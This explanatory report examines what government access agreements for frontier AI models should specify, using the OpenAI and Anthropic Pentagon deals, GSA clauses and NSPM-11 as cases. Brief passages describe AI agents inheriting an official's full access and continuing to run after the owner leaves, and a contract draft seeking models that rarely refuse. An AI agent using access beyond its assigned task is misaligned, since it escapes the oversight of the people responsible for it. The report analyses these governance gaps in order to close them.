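# Government access to frontier AI: what an access agreement should specify

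## What government access to frontier AI is, and which documents govern it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them, and since 2025 government bodies have become regular customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War) awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office [CDAO], 2025). Civilian agencies buy some of the same models for their office staff.

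Each of these arrangements rests on an access agreement, the contract or other instrument under which a government body may use a company's model. A well-drafted agreement includes an access specification, which states which agency may use the model, which people within it, for what purpose, on what legal basis, under which technical conditions and under whose oversight. Governments publish few of these texts. Most of what outsiders know comes from announcements by vendors (the companies that develop the models), draft contract clauses released for comment, and documents that journalists obtained by going to court.

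### The forms of access

In the simplest case, an agency buys a chat product, and its employees type in questions or paste in documents. Agencies got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models this way in August 2026, through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise authorised by FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). An older product, ChatGPT Gov, can run in Microsoft's Azure cloud or its separate government cloud (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and offers commercial models to the department's three million personnel (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

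With a programming interface, the agency's own software sends text to the model and stores or acts on the response, without a person typing each request. One script can submit the same question about each of a hundred thousand case files overnight. The "user" is then a program, and the instructions that shape each answer are in code that most of the agency's staff never see.

Military bodies also want models on classified networks, which are kept apart from the public internet. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were the first to run there. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the company's classified deployment as cloud-only, so the model runs in data centres and never on a drone or other device in the field. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the model, and OpenAI operates the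 safety stack, meaning the technical safeguards around a model (trained refusals, filters, monitoring and access controls). An undated War Department release names eight companies with agreements for classified networks, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which mainly supply cloud computing.

A vendor is furthest removed from the user when its model reaches the government through an integrator, a contractor that builds the model into its own software and sells that software to the government. Palantir built Anthropic's model, Claude, into its Maven Smart System, which the military reportedly used to generate proposed targets in the Iran campaign. *Military AI Policy by Contract*, by the procurement law scholar Tillipman (2026), points out that such a deployment involves two agreements, one between the government and the integrator and another between the integrator and the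 vendor. Anthropic also had a direct agreement with the Pentagon, but its terms did not necessarily determine what officers could do with Claude inside Maven.

### Access for use and access for testing

A government may also want access to a model in order to test it. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine models, sometimes before release, for abilities such as breaking into computer networks. They may need a model's safeguards switched off to do this, and they produce a report on what it can do. Other agencies use models to answer questions about, for example, a tax return or a suspect, and a person outside the agency may lose money or liberty if the answer is wrong. Terms that suit a testing laboratory (no filters, a handful of specialists, invented data) would be reckless in a benefits office.

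President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) also distinguishes testing from operational use. It allows temporary exceptions where an agency would otherwise have to drop a company, and it lists "test and evaluation arrangements" separately from operational needs.

The distinction is less clear in the contracts. The July 2025 awards paid for prototypes, but the four companies also agreed to join tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of coming models. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports these details from more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The prototypes became the basis of tools that now run on classified networks. An agreement written for an experiment needs different terms once officers rely on the results. The released papers include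 the classified-network terms of only one company, OpenAI, with long passages blacked out.

News reports also use "access" for a government's power to decide which other customers may have a new model. In July 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the administration had begun to approve who could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted-release programmes. The White House called participation voluntary. An access agreement between an agency and its supplier does not cover this kind of control over a market.

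### Why a general-purpose model needs a specification

Most government software does not need such a document, because the product itself limits how it can be used. A lawyer reviewing the purchase of a payroll system or a number-plate reader knows which uses to review. A frontier model accepts almost any text and returns text, so the same model under the same licence could be used by a typist tidying minutes, a detective looking for contradictions in a suspect's messages, and a targeting cell (the military staff who select and check targets for attack). The applicable law differs between these uses, as does the damage a confidently worded mistake would do.

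The Pentagon's plans cover this whole range. In the Department of War's AI strategy memo (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put leading models "directly in the hands" of all its personnel through GenAI.mil. In the same list of projects, he ordered AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

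Spreadsheets are also general-purpose, and nobody writes a specification for them, though one can hold a target list. But people using a spreadsheet do the judging themselves, so the number of staff limits how much judging gets done. A model does part of that work itself, thousands of times over, at little cost. An agency that lawfully held millions of messages and had forty analysts could read only a small fraction of them. Giving the analysts a model mostly removes that practical limit without changing the agency's legal authority to hold the messages.

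Pentagon officials have a different complaint, that specifications let a supplier govern the military. Toh and Mullins report that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, has argued that one company should not set the military's rules. His side prefers an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, with no further limits from the vendor. Such a clause covers only purpose, so officials still have to settle which staff get accounts, on which network, and who reads the logs.

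### The fields of a specification

A usable specification has seven fields, counting remedies, which drafters often put elsewhere in the agreement. For each field, the table lists the question it answers and what is publicly known about the OpenAI–Pentagon agreement, the best documented of the military deals.

| Field | Question | Public record of the OpenAI–Pentagon agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Which government body may use the model? | The Pentagon, without its intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) |
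| Users | Which people or programs in that body may send it requests? | Nothing published |
| Purpose | For which tasks may they use it? | All lawful purposes, with stated limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions |
| Legal basis | Which specific law empowers the agency to do the task? | A list of laws that intelligence work must comply with; no authority given task by task |
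| Technical conditions | Which model runs where, and with which safeguards? | Cloud only; OpenAI runs the safety stack |
| Oversight | Who approves, records and checks the use? | Cleared OpenAI staff take part; the government redacted the section headed "System Oversight" |
| Remedies | What can each side do when the other breaks the terms? | OpenAI states that it could terminate |

The entries come from OpenAI's published extracts and the papers released to The Intercept, so a blank cell may mean that a term is secret or that it doesn't exist. Some of the filled cells are also uncertain. OpenAI wrote that serving the NSA would require a new agreement, but SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would take "a follow-on modification" to the existing one. A modification is usually easier to sign than a new agreement.

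The legal basis entry should identify the statute or order that allows the office to collect the records for the stated purpose. Without that, nobody can tell whether a given request falls within the agency's powers. A promise to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, is not enough because it only states a limit on those powers.

### The governing documents

Five American texts from 2025 and 2026, one of them a pair of memos, supply most of the language now in use, and they bind different people. A presidential or departmental memo is an order to officials, and it binds a vendor only when those officials write it into a contract. A standard clause binds a contractor once it is in their contract, and a negotiated agreement binds only its parties. Tillipman calls the result "regulation by contract" and objects that bilateral deals lack the public deliberation and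 staying power of statutes. The European Union has gone further with a statute, the AI Act, which will place duties on public bodies that use high-risk systems but exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The oldest of the American texts are two memos issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* highlights M-25-22's preference for systems developed in the United States. Neither memo covers national security systems. Later documents still draw on both memos, and in June 2026 Trump cited M-25-21 as a source of the governance rules for other federal systems.

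The Department of War strategy memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 remains the Pentagon's governing instruction on AI. In it, he gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

That order conflicted with Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in late February the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Such a designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can exclude the supplier from government contracts. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that a federal judge in California overturned one such designation in August, but a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, in September.

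OpenAI signed its own classified-network terms on 27 February 2026, as an amendment to its July 2025 contract, and published extracts the next day. On 2 March, after a public backlash, it published further language on domestic surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a day later that the two sides had agreed to this wording but not yet formally signed it. In September a company spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance. The full contract was still unpublished then, and the released fragments are in dispute. One version describes models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed this version as the executed text and then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon both call it a rejected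 draft. Any reading of the agreement therefore relies on the extracts OpenAI chose to publish and the text the government left unredacted.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, wrote the main civilian document, contract clause 552.239-7001. It released a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), on 6 March 2026 and a heavily revised one on 17 June. The revision dropped a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

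GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its standing acquisition rules that works as policy until the agency rescinds or codifies it. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, gives the effective date as 19 October and adds that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and may also change existing contracts. GSA planned to add it on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of standing contracts from which agencies order, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A formal rulemaking with public comment is still to come. The June draft excluded models embedded in common products such as word processors, but the final text expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features, so even GSA evidently finds it hard to sort AI by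 type of product.

NSPM-11 is the most senior of these texts. Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, according to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. It replaced the previous administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and sets policy for AI in military, intelligence and other national security work. It includes a no-disable requirement, under which no vendor may be able to switch off, degrade or materially change a fielded system without government knowledge and approval. Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to produce a governance policy for national security systems, update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and issue a classified annex to the memorandum.

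## Which agency gets access, and by what contract

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic had three different relationships with the US government. The Pentagon was in court defending its finding that the company was a supply-chain risk. GSA was offering federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude (Wilkinson, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026). The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had obtained an exemption and was trying out Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). An agreement that named "the government" as the customer would have had to cover all three relationships.

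Agencies differ in what the law lets them do, how much they keep secret and who can call them to account. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) gives the example of Georgia's Department of Revenue, which has used ChatGPT to digitise tax forms. The department works under state tax law, and a taxpayer who gets a wrong bill can see it and appeal. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and classifies most of what it does, so a person harmed by one of its errors will probably never hear of it. It answers mainly to the congressional intelligence committees and, for some surveillance, to a court that sits in secret.

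An agreement with even a single department can be too broad. The Department of Homeland Security includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which detains and deports people. A licence to the department would give both agencies the same access. Narrower grants can also go wrong by leaving out an agency that helps defend networks. In April 2026 the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute had access to Mythos but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

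### The NSA exclusion

The best-known attempt to limit access within a department is OpenAI's exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, which would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. But the two contract clauses that OpenAI published alongside the exclusion on 2 March 2026 deal only with domestic surveillance. The exclusion appears in the company's own summary, as an assurance from the Pentagon, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could enforce it.

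It is also unclear which offices the exclusion covers. It plainly covers the Defense Intelligence Agency. The intelligence staff of a combatant command (a headquarters that runs military operations in one region or field) do similar work but don't belong to an intelligence agency. OpenAI's published terms include rules for "intelligence activities", which suggests that the parties expected some offices to use the model for such work.

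Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, is even harder to classify because the NSA's director also commands it. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), the nominee for the post listed four roles that come with it, including leading both organisations and protecting national security systems. The two organisations also have a joint task force on putting commercial models on the most highly classified networks. The Decoder reports that a Cyber Command officer will lead the task force and that the NSA's AI Security Center will provide most of the technical expertise. An agreement that excluded only the NSA would let the head of the task force use an OpenAI model but bar its NSA specialists from doing so.

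No new agreement between OpenAI and the NSA had become public by early December 2026. One could exist, since neither side has to announce a classified contract. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", though he did not name the companies it was talking to, Defense One reported.

A drafter can close most of these gaps by listing the components that may use the model and excluding all others until both sides sign an addition. The agreement should also specify whether a joint task force counts as a listed component, whether testing counts as a service, and whether an included office may process material for an excluded one. Without a rule on that last point, the NSA could send intercepts to a Cyber Command officer and get back the model's summary.

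### Who counts as a user

The agreement's user field identifies the people and programs within the named agency that may send requests. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to all its personnel, which may be good enough for drafting letters. For work that affects a person's benefits or liberty, the field should name units, because a unit has a defined job and a manager who can answer for it. If the field lists "fraud analysts in the claims branch", an auditor can spot an account that belongs to someone outside that group.

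Contractors do much of the government's work, often at the agency's desks and on its accounts, and they may include the vendor's own staff. OpenAI's February 2026 terms allow its engineers to work in settings including combatant commands, according to The Intercept. Officers may well turn to these engineers when the model refuses a request. The agreement should therefore specify whose instructions the engineers follow and whether they may submit requests for the agency. It should also end a contractor's access when the contract ends, and bar the contractor from using a discounted government account for other clients.

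Allied governments need separate treatment. Axios reported that OpenAI was already approaching foreign governments about its cyber model in spring 2026. A government that signs its own agreement becomes a separate customer under its own law. An allied liaison officer inside an American headquarters is a harder case, because she may have an account on the American system, and export controls could override what the agreement says about her. Even parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

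State and local bodies became eligible for access under OpenAI's September 2026 deal with GSA, which also covers tribal governments and all three federal branches. OpenAI estimates that about 23 million workers are eligible. Most state and local bodies get their powers from state law, and the OMB memos on federal use of AI do not bind them. OpenAI will also approve "every verified government entity" for Daybreak Blue, its access programme for cyber defenders. Verification can establish that a town's water department exists, but not which employees will use the tool or whether they are trained. Teams must apply separately for the stronger tier, Daybreak Red, which covers work such as testing whether an attack on a software flaw works.

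The newest kind of user is an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by May 2026 more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had adopted the department's AI platform and had built hundreds of thousands of agents. An agent that runs under an official's account can usually open everything the official can. If a major's agent reads 40,000 personnel files overnight, the log might record the major as the reader. The agent may also keep running after the major moves to another post. A specification can address these problems by requiring that each agent have its own identity, a named owner, narrower permissions than the owner has, and an end date.

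### The contract routes

An agency's terms depend heavily on how it buys access. Tillipman explains the main purchasing routes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology). Each route has its own default terms, which apply unless the parties negotiate others.

A standard purchase follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal contracts. Under Part 12, which covers commercial products, the agency starts from the product and terms the vendor already offers companies. The vendor's usage policy is therefore part of the contract unless the parties agree to remove it. The contracting officer can ask for wider rights, but the vendor may refuse or charge for them. The contract binds the agency and the company that signed it, which may be a reseller.

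Part 15 of the FAR lets an agency negotiate its own terms on usage rights, data and transparency. It suits a detailed access specification best, but agencies often avoid it for AI because it is slow. An agency can also acquire a model with almost no new purchase, when a supplier adds an AI assistant to office software the agency already licenses. The existing enterprise agreement then governs the assistant, and changing the terms for AI means renegotiating the whole agreement.

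The Pentagon made its July 2025 awards through other transaction agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and let the parties negotiate most of the terms. Anthropic's agreement is with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to the award notice reproduced by HigherGov, a database of government contracts, the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 of the $200 million at signing.

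Firms like this route. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and concluded that they prefer contracts they can negotiate, revise and sign quickly. But the resulting contracts are less uniform. The Intercept found that the released papers for Google and xAI have no counterpart to OpenAI's redacted oversight section. Those companies' unreleased terms for classified networks may contain one.

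Under GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, GSA first negotiates a master agreement with a supplier. An agency then places an order and inherits the master terms, which it has little authority to change, so a usage policy in the master agreement applies to every agency that orders the model. Each agency places and funds its own order, according to OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations*. The agency can specify its users and purposes in that order. This matters because GSA's June 2026 draft clause limits the government's licence to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, as Crowell & Moring explain in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

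Low prices draw agencies to the schedule. In August 2025 GSA secured ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency for a year, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). The new OpenAI deal runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. It cuts the licence fee from $15 per user a month to zero and halves the price of usage, with no minimum order. Anthropic's October 2026 deal cuts the price of usage by 40%, also with no minimum order, and replaces an earlier $1 offer.

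Wilkinson cites the analyst firm Gartner's view that usage-based bills are hard to predict, and a Forrester analyst's warning that a few heavy users can run up much of the cost. An agent left running overnight could do the same. GSA announced that agencies can buy OpenAI's offer directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces, so even here the contract may be with a company other than OpenAI.

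A purchase through an integrator involves two separate agreements, so each party can generally hold only its own counterparty to the terms. What it can do about a breach depends on the route. Besides using Claude through Palantir, the Pentagon used it to analyse imagery and other intelligence data in the pilot programme under the July 2025 awards, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Pentagon staff could therefore have been using the same model on different terms.

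### How limits get lost between the layers

GSA's June 2026 draft divides the supply chain into four roles. The developer designs and trains the model. The operator hosts and runs it, usually in a cloud. The integrator adapts it to a particular task with instructions, reference documents and filters. The service provider delivers the finished product to government users. The prime contractor, which signs with the agency, must work out which role each supplier fills and put the matching companion clause into that supplier's contract, a practice procurement lawyers call flowing down.

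Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool that summarises disability claims. It signs with a service provider, which got the tool from a software firm. The software firm runs a developer's model on a cloud company's servers. The draft forbids training a model on government data, so no company in the chain should train one on the claimants' medical records. But if the cloud company's contract lacks that clause, the company holding the records isn't bound by the ban, even though the service provider is. Crowell & Moring suggest that contractors check whether their existing supplier agreements permit the required clauses.

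A developer's own limits on its model also have to reach the agency, and flow-down clauses do not pass terms upward. If the developer's usage policy forbids letting the model make the final decision on a claim, that rule binds the company that bought access from the developer, but it reaches the caseworkers only if every later contract repeats it. Each company in between has some reason to soften the rule, because restrictions make the product harder to sell. The caseworkers may see only the software firm's brand and not know whose model they are using.

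A developer may also not learn how its tools are used. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. Military secrecy might have kept a direct supplier from knowing too, but a vendor that sells through an integrator may also lack any contractual right to ask.

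*GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that GSA's final clause includes some changes that industry groups had requested. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) found some earlier commenters relieved but still worried about how it would work. Whatever labels a contract uses, an agency can ask for a chart of every company between itself and the developer, showing the terms each has accepted on data, logs and the purpose of use. It can also require the vendor to show its limits on the screen where agency staff type.

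### When one agency both tests models and uses them

The NSA wants models partly because it helps to test them. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. It also created a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other offices, which models are capable enough to qualify. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

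Current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to Defense One. The agency also wants AI to speed up its analysts' work on large stores of data, according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

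The argument for combining the two jobs is that the necessary skills are scarce. People who break into foreign networks for a living are well placed to judge whether a model can do the same, and they can compare its methods with classified ones that a civilian laboratory may never see. Daily use may also expose faults that a 30-day test misses. Defense One (2026) reported in May that Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, called the NSA the place "where our real computational brains are" and thought it would be "insane" not to give it the most capable hacking tools.

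An agency that discovers a model is good at breaking into a certain kind of system has a reason to keep this quiet and use it, while hospitals and power companies would want to know so that they could patch their own systems. A developer that hopes to sell to the NSA may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary request for early access. According to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the scheme also covers choosing the trusted partners who get a model early, so officials who want a model for themselves could influence which other customers receive it. In December, VandeHei (2026) likened the NSA's role in a dispute over AI and encryption to "a secret regulatory regime" in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

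No public evidence shows that the NSA has misused test access, though outsiders would be unlikely to find any if the tests were classified. A civilian tester could provide a check. PYMNTS reported in *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release, and the centre has no spying mission that test access could serve. But in June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Britain keeps testing and spying further apart. Its AI Security Institute belongs to the science and technology ministry, and GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, is a separate agency.

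NSA specialists could still take part in tests that another agency leads, which would keep most of the benefit of their skill. A vendor can enforce some separation itself by signing one agreement for testing and another for use. The testing agreement would limit access to named evaluators, end with the test, forbid any use against a real target and require that the results go to a second agency. Kosiba has promised that a human will always "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of models complies with the law, but that check would not catch an analyst who kept using a test account for lawful intelligence work.

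## How the permitted purpose is written

Only the access agreement can forbid an analyst from using a test account for lawful intelligence work, and only if its purpose clause is narrower than the law. Drafters can write that clause in four main ways: allow every lawful use, list the allowed purposes and exclude the rest, allow broad use with a few named prohibitions, or limit use to the work described in a single order.

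### Any lawful use

In a January 2026 Department of War memo, Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language but left others to draft the clause. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as aimed at the vendor's technical safeguards as well as its contract terms.

GSA's March 2026 draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. The licence would have let the government's own contractors use the model and let agencies connect it to their systems for any such purpose. The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms in the vendor's usage policy. The draft also defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through GSA, so on a literal reading one agency could have run the model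 for another agency's purposes.

Permitting any lawful use appeals to officials because they don't have to predict what they will need or ask a company's permission in the middle of an operation. If Congress bans a practice, the agreement stops permitting it without any renegotiation.

Clauses that allow "any lawful purpose" can also come to permit more uses without renegotiation. If Congress repeals a restriction, or government lawyers (who usually decide first what is lawful) read it more loosely, the vendor has already agreed to the additional uses. Such a clause also doesn't tell staff, such as a claims officer, which uses are appropriate to their jobs, and it gives an auditor no basis for objecting to a use that is legal but unrelated to the agency's work.

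### Named prohibitions

Anthropic accepted broad military use but insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Tillipman, the company says its Pentagon contracts had never included either use. It reportedly wanted the contract to ban both and give it the power to enforce the bans itself.

A ban on a specific activity applies even where that activity is legal. If the Pentagon lawfully bought the location history of every phone in Ohio, an agreement permitting "any lawful use" would let its analysts analyze the data with Claude. A ban on mass domestic surveillance would prohibit that.

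Prohibitions on "mass" surveillance and "fully" autonomous weapons are open to dispute. "Mass" doesn't specify a number, so officials could argue that tracking 300 protesters is not mass surveillance. If a weapon chooses its own targets while an officer watches a screen and has ten seconds to stop it, lawyers could argue either way about whether it is fully autonomous. A drafter can replace these words with tests of whether officials had a reason to look at each person individually and whether a person approved each target. Even then, the two prohibitions would not restrict other uses, such as an agency letting a model decide which veterans lose a pension.

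The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms but accepted OpenAI's, which cover similar issues. Tillipman attributes this to OpenAI tying its limits to existing law and policy, which the government interprets, and so removing the risk of a vendor disabling the model during an operation.

### What OpenAI's words do

OpenAI announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The company's summary states all three without exceptions, but the contract language it published is more qualified.

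That language permits use of the system "for all lawful purposes", but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control for some class of weapon, the ban would no longer cover that class. Similarly, the limit on high-stakes decisions covers only those for which law, regulation, or Department policy already requires a human's approval.

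OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published extracts support this only in part. They date Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, to 25 January 2023, but they do so in a sentence about testing, and the sentence about human control gives no date. The National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 carry only their years of enactment, and Congress has amended both many times since. An unpublished part of the contract may tie all of these to their current versions. This matters because the update to the directive that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 may not be the last. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. A drafter who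 wants the old policy to keep applying should attach its text to the contract.

The February version of the surveillance limit barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", so an official could argue that any internal rule made the monitoring constrained. The 2 March version bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". It is wider than Anthropic's ban in one respect, because it omits the word "mass" and so deliberately tracking one American is enough to break it. A second sentence extends the limit to personal data bought from commercial brokers.

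The word "intentionally" narrows the prohibition. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map the contacts of a foreign arms dealer, and it returns the names, movements and family ties of forty people in Michigan. The analyst meant to study the dealer, so on a narrow reading nobody has intentionally surveilled an American, yet the department now holds forty profiles. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" and can make compliance depend on how officials describe a task, regardless of what the model produces.

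The phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which opens the March sentence, may mean only that the ban applies alongside existing law, or it may limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. Under the second reading, the sentence adds no restriction, because permission for "all lawful purposes" never covered unlawful surveillance. Tillipman finds the wording unclear in isolation but thinks the agreement's structure points to the second reading.

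The sentence on bought data is evidence for the first. Officials can often buy such data lawfully, so a ban that names it seems to prohibit something the law allows. But the sentence is weakly worded. It records what "the Department understands" the limit to prohibit, while a firmer draft would say what the department shall not do, and it covers only "deliberate" tracking. Both sentences also protect only "U.S. persons" and nationals. In surveillance law, a US person is a citizen, a permanent resident or one of certain American organisations, so the limit doesn't protect a student in Chicago on a visa.

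NSPM-11's surveillance ban has the same weakness. The ban, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, covers "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens, but officials were already barred from unlawful surveillance.

Tillipman suggests two repairs: define domestic surveillance so that it includes foreseeable by-products, or treat those by-products as events with their own controls. A clause could do both:

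> The agency shall not use the model to identify, locate or profile people in the United States, whatever the aim of the wider task. If an output does so anyway, the agency shall seal it and report it within two working days.

This wording would also prohibit a search for a missing hiker, so the parties would have to name rescue and similar work as exceptions.

### Use tied to one order

GSA abandoned the March licence after contractors objected. Under its June 2026 draft, the licence is "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work defined" in the contract or order, according to *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), by the law firm Venable. The licence lasts as long as the work does. An agency whose order covers using a model to reconcile invoices would need a new or amended order before using it to screen job applicants.

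How much this limits anyone depends on how the order describes the work. If a contracting officer writes "generative AI services in support of the agency's mission", the scope is nearly as wide as any lawful use. Busy offices have a reason to write it that way, since a broad description saves paperwork later. The phrase "contract or task/delivery order" leaves another gap, because a master contract may cover AI services of every kind while the order under it covers only invoices, and an official could cite whichever suits her. The agreement should state that the narrower one governs.

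Venable advises AI companies to watch the breadth of each order if they care how agencies use their models. They can't safely rely on their own usage policies. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, objected that the June draft overrode contractors' conflicting policies and commercial agreements. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause still overrides them, explicitly including click-through terms. A vendor that wants a ban on surveillance therefore has to get it into the order. Will describes the changes GSA made between the June draft and the final clause and reports none to the licence, so the scope limit has probably survived.

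GSA's March draft also included a true closed list, but it applied to the vendor, which could use government data "solely for the following permitted purposes": performing the contract, providing the support and maintenance it required, and anything else the contracting officer authorised in writing. GSA evidently thought a closed list was workable as long as someone could add to it. The same draft would have given the government an open-ended right to the vendor's model. GSA later adjusted its data rules for companies that do hosting, security and technical support, and the final clause lets them see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, as Will reports.

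### Four requests under three wordings

Suppose a national cyber agency has a defensive office, which holds the model account, and an offensive unit, which breaks into foreign networks. The defensive office receives four requests. A city water utility asks it to check the utility's pump software for flaws. The offensive unit then asks for the list of flaws, because a foreign water system runs the same software. A manager wants a summary of phone location data, bought from a broker, on residents who have passed near the utility's plant. The purchasing team wants the model to rank companies bidding to supply office furniture.

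The table shows how three purpose clauses apply to these requests. "Allows" means only that the clause does not block the request. The agency still needs legal authority for each task, and the utility's consent for the scan.

| Request | "Any lawful purpose" | "Cyber defence only" | "Any lawful purpose except domestic surveillance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the utility's software for flaws | Allows | Allows | Allows |
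| Pass the flaws to the offensive unit | Allows, if the law permits the sharing | Unclear | Allows, if the law permits the sharing |
| Summarise bought location data on residents | Allows, if the purchase and the search are lawful | Forbids | Unclear |
| Rank the furniture bidders | Allows, within procurement law | Forbids | Allows, within procurement law |

The surveillance ban changes the result for only one request, and it is unclear whether the ban forbids that one. A broker, not the agency, collected the data, so the manager can say that summarising a purchased file is analysis rather than surveillance. OpenAI's sentence on bought data would remove most of this doubt, because it covers the "use" of such data as well as its purchase. It might still allow a count of the phones that passed the gate, since a count tracks nobody in particular.

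The closed list clearly rules out two of the cases, but it is less clear whether it rules out the offensive unit's. The model's work was defensive, and forwarding the results took only an email. Many soldiers would also argue that breaking into an enemy's network is a way of defending one's own. The manager could try a similar argument about the location data by claiming to be looking for someone who had tampered with the pumps.

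A definition fixes both problems if it covers whose systems the agency may examine and who may receive the results:

> "Cyber defence" means finding and repairing flaws in systems whose operator has consented in writing. The agency may give the results only to that operator and the maker of the software. Nobody may use the results to enter another party's system.

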